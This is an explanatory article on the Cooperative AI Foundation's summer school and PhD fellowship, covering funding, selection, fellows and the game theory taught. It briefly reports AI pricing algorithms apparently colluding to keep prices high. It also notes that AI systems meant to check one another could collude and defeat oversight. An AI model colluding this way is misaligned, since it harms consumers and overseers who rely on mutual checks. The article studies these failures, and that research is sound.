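# The Cooperative AI Summer School and PhD Fellowship of the Cooperative AI Foundation

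## The foundation, its field and its two training programmes

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a UK charity that funds and carries out research in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems cooperate with each other and with people. It also trains researchers through two programmes. The Cooperative AI Summer School brings early-career researchers together for a few days each year, and the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship supports doctoral students over several years. The first school took place in 2023, and CAIF announced the first group of PhD Fellows in January 2025. The field is only a few years older than these programmes.

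### What cooperative AI studies

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes the field as AI research that tries to help "individuals, humans and machines, to find ways to improve their joint welfare". This includes work on AI agents (systems that act with some independence on behalf of a person or organisation) that have to deal with others, such as a self-driving car that must merge into traffic. It also includes tools that help people cooperate with each other, such as translation software or systems for making group decisions.

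Dafoe and colleagues classify situations by how much the parties' interests agree. In pure common interest, whatever is good for one party is good for all. In pure conflict, as in chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. In mixed-motive settings, interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, the buyer and seller of a house both want a sale but disagree about the price.

Most situations leave some room for cooperation. If two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and in the great majority the players have at least some interest in common. Machine learning researchers had still paid a good deal of attention to pure conflict. Dafoe and colleagues estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of the citations to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to research on purely conflicting interests, compared with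 2 per cent in economics and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research. The figures cover the literature before 2021 and are rough, because they sorted the papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma".

The best-known mixed-motive setting is the prisoner's dilemma, which could also arise between AI agents. CAIF's first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., February 2025), describes an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. Suppose Anna and Ben each have an assistant that can either cooperate, by booking one table, or defect, by booking a table at every restaurant. The numbers below give the value of each outcome to Anna, then to Ben.

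| | Ben's assistant cooperates | Ben's assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna's assistant cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Anna's assistant defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben's assistant cooperates, Anna's assistant gets her 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Ben's assistant defects, hers gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for Anna in both cases, and the same reasoning holds for Ben. Both assistants therefore defect, and each user gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have got if both had cooperated. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Each assistant made the best choice for its own user, and neither malfunctioned or disobeyed.

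This is the main reason for treating cooperative AI as a field separate from AI alignment, which tries to make an AI system's aims match those of the people it serves. Perfectly aligning both assistants would not change any number in the table. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem, because there is one clear principal (the person or group on whose behalf the system acts). Cooperative AI deals mainly with "horizontal" problems, where several principals have preferences that count. It takes those preferences as given and studies bargaining, trust, credible communication and commitment between the parties.

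A binding agreement would change the outcome. If each assistant could commit to cooperating provided the other did too, they would be choosing between 3 each and 1 each. Commitment is one of four capabilities that Dafoe and colleagues want research to focus on, along with understanding other agents, communicating with them and building institutions such as norms or legal systems.

Hammond and colleagues also discuss a possibility more relevant to AI than to people. Many agents may run on the same underlying model, so an agent might expect its opponent to reason just as it does. Let *p* be the probability that the opponent makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. With the numbers above, cooperating has an expected value of 3*p*, and defecting has an expected value of *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating is better once *p* exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Decision theorists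 disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theorists think it is, because an agent's own choice is evidence of what a similar agent will do. Causal decision theorists think it isn't, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the other agent's choice, and defecting has a higher payoff whatever the other agent does.

Economists, game theorists and multi-agent researchers had worked on cooperation for decades before 2020, so the subject may not need its own field. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge this earlier work, and describe the new field as a bet that researchers in these areas will achieve more by working together and with a shared vocabulary.

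A more serious difficulty is that cooperative skills can also be used for harm. An agent that understands others well can also deceive them, and the ability to make binding promises can be used to make binding threats. The Cooperative AI Foundation says on its website that it therefore favours "differential progress", meaning research that advances skills useful for cooperation faster than skills that also serve manipulation or coercion. This distinction may be hard to apply in practice, because the ability to make commitments serves both cooperation and coercion.

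### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

A multi-agent risk is a harm that arises from the interaction of several AI systems. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure by whether the agents share a goal and whether their cooperation is desirable.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two language models that had to make way for emergency vehicles. They trained one on the American convention of pulling over to the right and the other on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now very old, but greater capability alone would not remove the problem, because each convention works well only when all drivers follow it.

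Conflict here means any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that could be better for one party without being worse for another. This is broader than the everyday meaning and includes double-booking restaurants as well as war. Overuse of a shared resource is a common form. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a test in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapse in only 54 per cent of cases.

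The third failure, collusion, is cooperation that harms the people the systems are meant to serve, or others. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and by 9 per cent in non-monopoly markets generally. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to keep prices high together. The evidence is indirect because it comes from margins and not from any observed agreement, and the lack of an observed agreement also makes such collusion difficult to police. Collusion matters for AI safety too, because several proposed safeguards rely on one AI system to check another and would fail if the two cooperated.

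Progress in AI will probably affect the three failures differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating, because agents with identical goals have no reason to mislead one another. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents are also better at pursuing selfish aims or shared but harmful ones.

### The foundation since 2021

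Dafoe and colleagues wrote their paper for a workshop at NeurIPS 2020, a large machine-learning conference. In May 2021 six researchers argued for the field in a *Nature* commentary, which the University of Waterloo summarises. They called for more research on cooperative games, norms and social tools, and for closer links with the social sciences. They also announced the new foundation. Four of them, Allan Dafoe, Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz and Thore Graepel, have since served as trustees.

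The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) began with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. The Center changed its name to Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the EA Forum wiki entry *Polaris Ventures*, and is now called Macroscopic Ventures. The funder's aims include reducing the risk of catastrophic conflict, partly through cooperative AI. CAIF became a company on 30 June 2021, and the Charity Commission for England and Wales registered it as a charity on 12 December 2022. Its legal purposes are to advance education and research, and to protect public safety by promoting the safe use, development and regulation of AI.

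CAIF still depended almost entirely on one funder, Macroscopic Ventures, in 2024. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) reports income of £2.37 million and spending of £1.73 million. Macroscopic Ventures provided $3.0 million that year, under a four-year commitment of $11.4 million, which was nearly all of CAIF's income at the exchange rates of the time. The funder also has a say in how CAIF is run, since Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, joined the board in June 2025. An independent auditor approved the accounts, but the audit opinion does not cover the trustees' description of what the programmes achieved.

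In June 2026 CAIF joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in a call for research proposals worth up to $10 million, with support from Google.org. The call funds research on large populations of agents that different organisations build and deploy. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) says this research is needed partly because most safety evaluations examine models in isolation. Researchers could request up to $1 million per project to build test environments, study how networks of agents behave, strengthen systems for identity and reputation, or develop ways to monitor agents after deployment. The partners expect commercial interests to solve some of these problems and want to fund work on those that the market neglects. Schmidt Sciences manages the call, whose budget is several times larger than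 CAIF's total spending in 2024.

CAIF's leadership changed in the same year. A managing director and a research director had led the staff jointly until the board appointed Brigit Goebelbecker as the first chief executive from October 2026. She came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, where she had worked on strategy (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*). In its advertisement for the post, *Chief Executive Officer*, CAIF wrote that advanced agents were entering society much sooner than it had expected, and that its activities, and even its understanding of cooperative AI, might have to change. It also listed diversifying its funding among the new chief executive's tasks.

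### The summer school and the PhD fellowship

The summer school is an in-person event that lasted four days in 2024 and five in 2026. Participants attend talks by established researchers and present their own work. In recent years, they have also developed a project in a team. CAIF originally aimed the school at people fairly new to the field, but the 2026 edition was for those already working in or close to it.

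The PhD fellowship supports current and prospective doctoral students at universities around the world. Fellows receive annual budgets for conferences, computing and wellbeing, travel funding for CAIF's events, and opportunities to work with its researchers (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 2026). The top-ranked fellows, called CAIF Scholars, also receive money for living expenses for up to three years.

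### Other programmes with similar names

CAIF supports several other forms of training that are easy to confuse with the summer school and fellowship. *Introduction to Cooperative AI*, an eight-week online course, is the least demanding. It takes about five hours a week, including a 90-minute discussion group, and covers game theory, cooperative agents, AI for human cooperation and how such research can backfire. Applicants need little prior knowledge; earlier participants include a software engineer and a freelance journalist. CAIF regards the course as a common first step towards the summer school. However, the summer 2026 course ran from 6 July to 28 August, with the school in the middle, so anyone starting with that edition would have had to wait for a later school.

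The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship has the most confusing name, since a place on it did not make anyone a CAIF PhD Fellow. It was a three-month programme in Cape Town that ended in April 2026 and had 10 fellows, who worked on short research projects with mentors from universities and Google DeepMind. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, AI Safety South Africa ran the programme, and CAIF provided funding and research oversight. Claude Formanek, a PhD Fellow from the 2025 cohort, worked there as a research manager.

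CAIF also pays for places in programmes that other organisations run. One is the PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship, which compares intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems and has a cooperative AI track. Aron Vallinder, a fellow on that track, studied whether norms of cooperation can develop and persist in populations of language-model agents. The other is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs new researchers with mentors in AI safety. CAIF's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* lists $34,147 for two MATS scholars in 2024–2025, Jinyeop Song and Zora Che. Song worked on measuring how much power language-model agents acquire, and Che worked on how accurately language models judge their own knowledge and that of other models. Che was also in the first cohort of PhD Fellows.

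## Places, costs, selection and numbers

### The four summer schools

The summer schools have alternated between the south of England and North America. In the table, the lower fee is for students and independent researchers, and the higher fee is for faculty and other working professionals.

| Year | Dates | Place | Fees | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 16–19 July | London | £249 / £499 | No figure found |
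| 2024 | 19–23 June | Santa Cruz, California | $350 / $700 | No figure found |
| 2025 | 9–13 July | Marlow, near London | £250 / £500 | Over 65 |
| 2026 | 3–7 August | Toronto | £275 / £550 | 45 |

The Cooperative AI Foundation's page for the first school now gives the 2024 dates, apparently by mistake. The hotel nights listed there, Sunday to Tuesday, fit 16–19 July 2023.

The attendance figures come from CAIF's own accounts, *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* and *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap*. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) summarises CAIF's work up to the end of 2024 but doesn't give attendance for either of the earlier schools. Attendance fell by about 30 per cent between 2025 and 2026. CAIF seems to have planned this, because it promised "a small cohort of peers" and mentioned limited capacity in its call for applications, *Summer School 2026*.

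The fee covers a hotel room, breakfasts, lunches and dinner on the first night. In 2025 the student fee was £250 for four nights at the Crowne Plaza in Marlow, or £62.50 a night including most meals, so CAIF very probably subsidised even the participants who paid. They still had to pay for travel, any visa and the other dinners.

CAIF waives the fee for people whose university or employer can't pay it, if they provide a letter of support from a supervisor or someone in a similar position. Help with other costs has become more formal over time. For the first two schools, CAIF told people who couldn't afford the flights to get in touch. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Summer School 2025* offered bursaries for travel, visas and food, and CAIF offered them again in 2026. CAIF's calls don't include the number of people who received a waiver or bursary, so it's hard to know how much this support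 widened access.

The time between acceptance and the event also matters to anyone who needs a visa. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Summer School 2024*, applicants were due to hear by 10 May, 40 days before the school began in California on 19 June. In 2025 CAIF moved its decisions to 10 April, 90 days before the school, and gave visas as the reason.

### How CAIF selects participants

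Applicants to the first schools had to be over 18 and have a basic grounding in AI and the mathematics behind it. If too many people applied, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) would give priority to those with the strongest evidence of interest in cooperative AI, those already in graduate study or relevant work, and those from under-represented backgrounds. All else being equal, it would also favour people who had been unable to attend earlier schools or might be unable to attend later ones. CAIF lists these rules on its 2023 page but probably last edited them for 2024, since the page also contains references to US visas and "past summer schools".

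Applicants used the 2024 form, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2024*, to submit a CV and two answers of up to 200 words each. They explained why they wanted to learn more about cooperative AI and which challenges they thought were most important for the field to solve.

By 2025 CAIF was judging applications by five criteria:

- potential for impact
- motivation and engagement with cooperative AI
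- timing and fit with the applicant's career stage
- prioritisation of challenges in cooperative AI
- contribution to the summer school group

The 2024 questions match two of these, motivation and prioritisation, so CAIF may have used similar criteria a year earlier. An under-represented background is no longer a separate criterion, but CAIF still encourages applicants who have one and may consider it under contribution to the group. CAIF also tries to select a mix of disciplines. It wants more people with a strong background in computer science and game theory, but also researchers from the social sciences and complex systems science, and people who apply theory in real-world settings.

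In 2026 CAIF added an expression of interest stage before the full application. Applicants had to submit a piece of written work from the previous two years on cooperative AI or a closely related topic. They had to be its main author or a significant co-author. CAIF then invited them to complete the full application, turned them down or, in exceptional cases, offered them a place immediately.

This made it harder for newcomers to get in, since interest and general ability alone are no longer enough. The Cooperative AI Foundation eased the requirement by accepting course essays, research proposals and substantial blog posts as well as papers, and said that a thoughtful blog post was as valid as a published paper. It would not consider work that appeared to be mainly AI-generated. People with nothing to submit could take the online course first, and those who did well might get a direct invitation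 to apply.

The change continued a trend. In 2025 CAIF promised "a firm grounding" in the field but already looked for a track record of impressive work. By 2026 it described the school as an advanced programme with more emphasis on practical projects. At least four of the 45 participants that year were PhD Fellows: Matīss Apinis, Nathaniel Sauerberg, Akash Agrawal and Claude Formanek.

It isn't possible to calculate an acceptance rate for the school. CAIF wrote in its 2025 call that it had received "many more applications than places" in the previous two years, but it gave no numbers.

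### What the fellowship pays

CAIF has reduced the fellowship's financial support in each new round.

| | 2025 round | 2026 round | 2027 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Living costs** | Up to $40,000 a year for each fellow | Up to $40,000 a year for CAIF Scholars only | None |
| **Tuition** | Paid where needed | Apparently none | None |
| **Duration** | Yearly renewal during the PhD | Up to three years | One year, with possible extensions |

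In the first round, the $40,000 was a ceiling on a fellow's total income for living costs, and CAIF topped up whatever the fellow already received. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives the example of a student with a stipend of $25,000:

$40,000 − $25,000 = $15,000 a year from CAIF

A student with no stipend could get the full $40,000. A student who already had $40,000 or more would get no money for living costs but could still receive the other benefits. CAIF chose this method over equal payments because it wanted to put fellows on an equal footing. As a result, winning another scholarship might not make a fellow better off. If a fellow with a $25,000 stipend won another $10,000, CAIF's share would fall from $15,000 to $5,000 under this formula.

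CAIF covered tuition on top of this amount, as it also stated in its notice of the first round, *Apply to the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship by October 14th*. It would not pay fees that a university or supervisor would normally cover. It promised to renew the support each year for the whole PhD if the fellow kept working on cooperative AI. The same page now also contains a three-year limit, next to a date from the 2026 round, so it is unclear whether the limit applies to the first cohort.

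For 2026, CAIF separated the fellowship from living-cost funding. All fellows would get budgets for conferences and computing, but only "exceptional candidates" would also get up to $40,000 a year, according to Granted AI's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellows Program (2026 Cohort)*, a funding directory's copy of the call. That copy does not list tuition among the benefits, and *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)*, an AI-written listing on effectivealtruism.org, states that the fellowship did not cover it.

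The Cooperative AI Foundation says the CAIF Scholars, who receive money for living costs, are among the top 1 per cent of applicants, but it doesn't name them or say how many there are. One per cent of that round's 240 applicants would be two or three people.

Cost is a plausible reason for the change, although CAIF gave none when it announced the fellows. Paying 16 fellows the maximum would have cost $640,000 a year before tuition, more than a quarter of CAIF's 2024 spending. The actual cost was probably lower, because many doctoral students already have a stipend. Three Scholars would cost at most $120,000 a year.

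CAIF has stopped paying new fellows' living costs. Its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* states that CAIF "won't be providing tuition or living stipends" this year. New fellows will instead receive $7,000 a year for conferences, other research travel and computing, and $600 a year for wellbeing and productivity expenses such as exercise or software. They can also get small equipment grants, and CAIF will continue to fund their travel to its events. The change presumably doesn't affect the 2026 Scholars, whom CAIF promised up to three years of support.

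The two budgets total $7,600, less than a fifth of the old maximum for living costs. They still help students who already have a salary or scholarship, particularly those whose experiments need a lot of computing. But they won't allow someone with a PhD place and no funding to take up that place, as the first round could. The new terms may therefore favour students at universities that fund their doctoral students well.

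The 2027 fellowship is also less secure because it lasts one year. The Cooperative AI Foundation says active fellows can easily extend it if their research stays focused on cooperative AI, but extensions depend on how much funding the foundation allocates to the programme.

Applications close on 20 December 2026, and CAIF aims to decide by the end of January 2027. Applicants must already be doing a PhD or plan to start one in 2027. They submit a CV, a two-page research proposal and answers to a few short questions. In the first two rounds they also needed two reference letters, but CAIF does not list these in its latest instructions.

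### Which research qualifies

Fellows can work in any department of any accredited university, but their research must deal with multi-agent or cooperation problems involving AI. It should also be relevant to the most advanced systems, including future ones, and aim to make a major contribution to AI development that benefits society.

CAIF assesses each proposal on how important the results would be and how likely the applicant is to achieve them. It also considers whether somebody else would soon do very similar work anyway, and whether the research could cause harm, for example by helping people build more dangerous systems.

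CAIF generally won't fund work on aligning one AI system with one person. Such work involves two agents, but only one set of interests counts, so it belongs to AI alignment. It becomes a cooperation problem when a second person's interests also count, for example when one assistant has to choose a restaurant for two people.

For a similar reason, CAIF rates work on agents that all share the same goal lower for impact. It believes the most important cooperation failures occur when agents have different objectives. It also distinguishes "AI for cooperation" from "cooperation for AI", so a project on helping companies or governments work together to build AI would not necessarily qualify.

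In the first two rounds, CAIF also preferred research with a clear path to very large benefits over narrower applications such as coordination between self-driving cars. Its two examples were tools for collective decisions that could work for vast populations and technical research on avoiding the most severe conflicts involving AI. It was less interested in projects that relied on features of current systems that later systems might lack, or in theory with assumptions too restrictive to apply to real systems.

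In its definition for 2025 and 2026, CAIF wrote that a multi-agent problem typically had several AI agents, or several people and at least one AI agent. For 2027, it mentions only several AI agents. This might put research on AI tools for human deliberation at a disadvantage, although CAIF still welcomes strong proposals on any cooperation problem involving AI. It plans to update its research priorities in 2027.

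### Applicants and fellows

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) chose 16 fellows from 177 applications, or 9 per cent, in the first round, according to its *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. In the second round it chose 14 from 240, or 6 per cent.

Tilli instead gives 150 applications for the first round, which would make the rate 11 per cent. The figure of 177 is probably right, because CAIF later reported that applications had risen by 35 per cent between the rounds. The rise to 240 is 36 per cent from 177, but would be 60 per cent from 150. The lower number may be a rounded or early count.

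Applications rose by about a third even though most fellows would no longer get money for living costs. This suggests that interest in the field was growing, or at least that more people had heard of the fellowship. The low acceptance rates are weaker evidence of quality, because CAIF screens out some proposals before the full review and hasn't said how many of the 417 applications were out of scope or had little chance.

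The fellows came mostly from well-known American and British universities. Of the 30 fellows in the two cohorts, 25 named a current university in the biographies CAIF published with its announcements.

| University | 2025 cohort | 2026 cohort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| University of Oxford | 2 | 2 | 4 |
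| Harvard University | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Nine others, with one fellow each | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Not stated | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford account for 14 of the 25 fellows. Only three fellows were at universities outside the United States and Britain: Claude Formanek in Cape Town, Karim Abdel Sadek in Amsterdam and Matīss Apinis in Latvia. These affiliations are weak evidence of where the fellows grew up, and some fellows may since have moved to another university for their PhD. Still, the first two cohorts were geographically narrow, even though CAIF accepts applications from every region and especially welcomes under-represented groups.

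Nearly all the fellows who named a field worked in computer science or machine learning. The clearest exceptions were three members of the 2026 cohort, who were studying statistics, cognitive science and information. None of the biographies places a fellow in a law, economics or politics department, although CAIF says it considers both technical and governance research.

Prospective students can apply, and six of the 30 people CAIF selected appear not to have started a PhD when it announced them: three master's students, one Harvard undergraduate and two researchers at MATS, the mentoring programme in AI safety.

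Eight of the 30 fellows had a doctoral supervisor who has lectured at the summer school. Vincent Conitzer, Jakob Foerster and Christian Schroeder de Witt each supervised two of them, and Ariel Procaccia and Eugene Vinitsky each supervised one. A ninth fellow, Abdel Sadek, was doing an internship partly under Michael Dennis, who spoke at the 2024 school.

The order of events weakens the case that this was favouritism. *Rachel Freedman selected as inaugural Cooperative AI Fellow* (2024) shows that CAIF had chosen at least some of the first fellows by late November 2024. It was published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where Freedman was a doctoral student. Schroeder de Witt and Vinitsky first lectured at the school in July 2025, so only five fellows had a supervisor who had already taught there when CAIF selected them.

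The field is also small, and CAIF would naturally invite the heads of the leading research groups to lecture. Their students would be strong candidates for the fellowship even if the reviewers knew nothing about the school. CAIF's announcements don't include how many unsuccessful applicants also had a lecturer as their supervisor, so we can't tell from them whether the connection helped. If the share was about a quarter, similar to that among successful applicants, the connection probably made no difference.

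One fellow, Chandler Smith, had a more direct connection, as he was a research engineer at the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) when it announced the first cohort. CAIF staff and external experts had assessed the applications, and CAIF does not tell applicants who reviewed their proposals. CAIF listed Smith's job in his published biography but did not say how it had handled the potential conflict of interest.

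## What the summer school teaches, and who teaches it

The summer schools have covered six broad subjects. Game theory and collective decisions have been part of the program every year, while law and security are more recent additions.

| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Game theory** | Vincent Conitzer, Caspar Oesterheld | Fei Fang, Joseph Halpern | Vincent Conitzer, Kate Larson | Caspar Oesterheld |
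| **Learning agents** | Noam Brown, Michael Dennis, Yali Du, Jakob Foerster, Edward Hughes, Natasha Jaques, Joel Leibo | Noam Brown, Edward Hughes | Eugene Vinitsky | Marc Lanctot |
| **Collective decisions** | Nisarg Shah | Rachel Freedman, Nisarg Shah | Zarinah Agnew, Ariel Procaccia, Audrey Tang | Nisarg Shah |
| **Norms and law** | – | Gillian Hadfield | – | Noam Kolt, Tan Zhi-Xuan |
| **Security, evaluation and human influence** | – | – | Nora Ammann, Christian Schroeder de Witt, Cecilia Tilli, Michael Wellman | Zhijing Jin |
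| **Choice of research problems** | – | – | Lewis Hammond | Lewis Hammond |

The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2023 schedule lists speakers but no lecture titles, so the table groups some of them by research field. The table omits Hammond, Jesse Clifton, Akbir Khan and Zhengyao Jiang because their subjects are unclear.

For 2024, CAIF's event page lists only the speakers it had announced in advance, but recordings confirm most of them. Class Central, an index of online courses, lists six lectures from that year:

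- Noam Brown, *Self-Play in Artificial Intelligence*
- Fei Fang, *Game Theory and Machine Learning for Addressing Societal Challenges*
- Rachel Freedman, *Computational Social Choice and AI Value Learning*
- Gillian Hadfield, *Normative Intelligence*
- Edward Hughes, *Neuro-Symbolic Methods for Open-Ended Cooperative AI*
- Nisarg Shah, *Achieving Cooperative Outcomes in Mixed Settings*

The index also lists Halpern's *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* without a year, but CAIF announced him only for 2024. CAIF also announced Dennis for 2024, but no recording seems to confirm that he spoke then, although he is on the 2023 schedule. Freedman, who was not on the announced list, lectured at the school about five months before CAIF selected her as one of its first PhD Fellows.

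### Game theory and equilibrium selection

Conitzer, who directs a cooperative AI laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a lecture called *Foundations of Cooperative AI* in 2023. His 2025 lecture on the same subject dealt with forms of cooperation that are possible between AI agents but not between people. For example, agents that can verify each other's commitments could make the conditional agreement that solves the prisoner's dilemma between Anna's and Ben's assistants.

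Larson, of the University of Waterloo, lectured in 2025 on coalitions and whether their members would want to leave. Suppose that any two of three agents can earn 100 together, and all three can earn 120. To keep every pair from leaving, each pair must receive at least 100. The amounts for the three pairs then add up to at least 300. This sum counts every agent twice, so the three agents would need at least 150 in total. No division of 120 is stable, even though the three agents earn most by staying together.

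Oesterheld's 2026 lecture was about equilibrium selection, the problem of how agents settle on one equilibrium when a game has several. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online curriculum, gives the example of two friends who want to meet in town but can't communicate and prefer different places. In the version below, Anna's and Ben's assistants must agree on one of two plans.

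| | Ben's assistant chooses plan A | Ben's assistant chooses plan B |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna's assistant chooses plan A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Anna's assistant chooses plan B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Both agreements are equilibria, because neither assistant gains by abandoning an agreed plan. But Anna prefers A and Ben prefers B. If each assistant holds out for its own user's favourite, both users get nothing.

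There is also an equilibrium in which the assistants choose at random. Each holds out with probability 3/4, which makes the other indifferent between holding out and giving way. They agree in only 3/8 of cases (2 × 3/4 × 1/4), and each user gets 0.75 on average. Anna and Ben would each get more from either agreement.

Some obvious remedies recreate the same problem. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld discusses a race to make the first binding commitment. Both sides might commit at the same time, or one might ignore the other's commitment. One side could instead pay the other to give way, but they would then have to bargain over the price.

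Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a different approach, the safe Pareto improvement, which changes how a game is played so that no party ends up worse off, whichever way the original game would have gone. In Oesterheld's example, two countries can each send an army to claim the same territory, and if both do, they go to war. Each country leaves the decision to a group of experts. The two governments agree to send a person with a flag instead of an army, and they tell the experts to treat a clash between two flags as if it were as bad as a war. The experts face the same choice as before and should make the same decision, but if both countries press their claims, they plant two flags instead of going to war.

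The assistants could do something similar. Suppose Anna and Ben arrange a fallback worth 0.5 to each if the negotiation fails, but tell their assistants to negotiate as if failure were still worth 0.

| What the assistants do | Original result | Result with the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on plan A | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Agree on plan B | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Fail to agree | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Nobody has to predict which assistant will give way. The fallback changes nothing if the assistants would always have agreed, but it raises each user's average from 0.75 to about 1.06 if they would have failed to agree in 5/8 of cases, as in the random equilibrium.

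The instruction to ignore the fallback affects how often the assistants agree. If they took the fallback into account, they would lose less by holding out, and in the random equilibrium each would hold out 5/6 of the time. They would then fail to agree in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 62.5 per cent when they ignore it.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) gives a formal definition. Each outcome of the original game must correspond to one or more outcomes of the new game that are at least as good for every party, and at least one possible outcome must be strictly better. To establish this, the paper assumes that agents play two games with the same structure in the same way. That seems reasonable for software that considers only the payoffs, but less certain for agents that respond to how a situation is described, since they might fight harder over an army than over a flag.

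Getting the parties to adopt an improvement may also be difficult. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni points out that they might insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. They might also make higher demands because they know that failure would harm them less. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024) identified conditions under which all parties would choose the same improvement and each would do at least as well as by giving way completely. In Anna and Ben's game, that means a fallback worth at least 1 to each. These conditions are demanding because each party must be able to verify how the other would have responded to different commitments.

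Recent work has extended the idea to more games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let the parties destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other or sign insurance-like contracts with an outsider. In experiments, their methods performed substantially better than earlier ones. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies similar reasoning to designing rules, such as those of an auction. A designer could sometimes show that one set of rules is better than another without knowing which equilibrium the participants will reach.

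In his 2026 lecture, Oesterheld also recommended work on how well language models reason about conceptual problems such as fair bargaining. DiGiovanni reports, from informal experience rather than a benchmark, that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material.

### Learning agents and populations of strategies

Half of the 14 people on the 2023 schedule worked mainly on learning agents. Much of this research uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents by trial and reward in a shared environment. Brown, an OpenAI researcher who co-created the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus, spoke in 2023 on *Learning to Cooperate and Compete via Self Play*. In self-play, an agent improves by playing against copies of itself. Foerster's lecture, *Opponent-Shaping and Interference in General-Sum Games*,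 was about agents that choose their actions partly to influence what other agents learn.

Vinitsky, of New York University, spoke in 2025 about building agents that can work with people despite learning from little or no human data. Such data is expensive and scarce, and it often lacks the rare situations that matter most, such as those that lead to car accidents. But an agent trained only with copies of itself may pick up habits that people don't share.

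Two of the 2023 lecturers, Jaques and Leibo, have since co-written a paper that connects learning with equilibrium selection. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual practice of training an agent as if the rest of the world were fixed. Once people start using the agent, others change their behaviour in response, and the training data no longer matches the conditions the agent faces. The paper treats cooperation as the process by which interdependent parties select an equilibrium.

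This also makes agents hard to evaluate, because a strategy that does well against one opponent may do badly against another. Wellman, of the University of Michigan, presented meta-game analysis as a way to make progress on this in 2025. In 2026 Lanctot, of Google DeepMind, discussed Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which uses the same kind of analysis to create new strategies. It works as follows:

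1. Take a small set of strategies, play them all against each other and record the average payoffs in a table. This table is itself a game, the meta-game, in which each player chooses a strategy from the set.
2. Find an equilibrium of the meta-game. This is often a mixture, with each strategy played some of the time.
3. Train a new strategy to do as well as possible against that mixture.
4. Add the new strategy to the set and repeat until training no longer finds an improvement.

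In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the set contains only "always play rock", the best response is paper. With rock and paper in the set, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, and the best response to that is scissors. With all three in the set, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No strategy does better than break even against this mixture, so the process stops.

Mixed-motive games are harder because the meta-game can have several equilibria. In Anna and Ben's game, this happens if the set contains one strategy that always holds out and another that always gives way. The researcher then needs a rule for choosing an equilibrium, and that rule affects which strategies PSRO trains next, so PSRO doesn't remove the problem of equilibrium selection.

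Its main attraction is that it can approximate equilibria in games too large to solve exactly. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a version in which a language model writes each new strategy as computer code. Its results were competitive with existing methods, and people can read the code to see how a strategy works. Lanctot is one of the paper's four authors.

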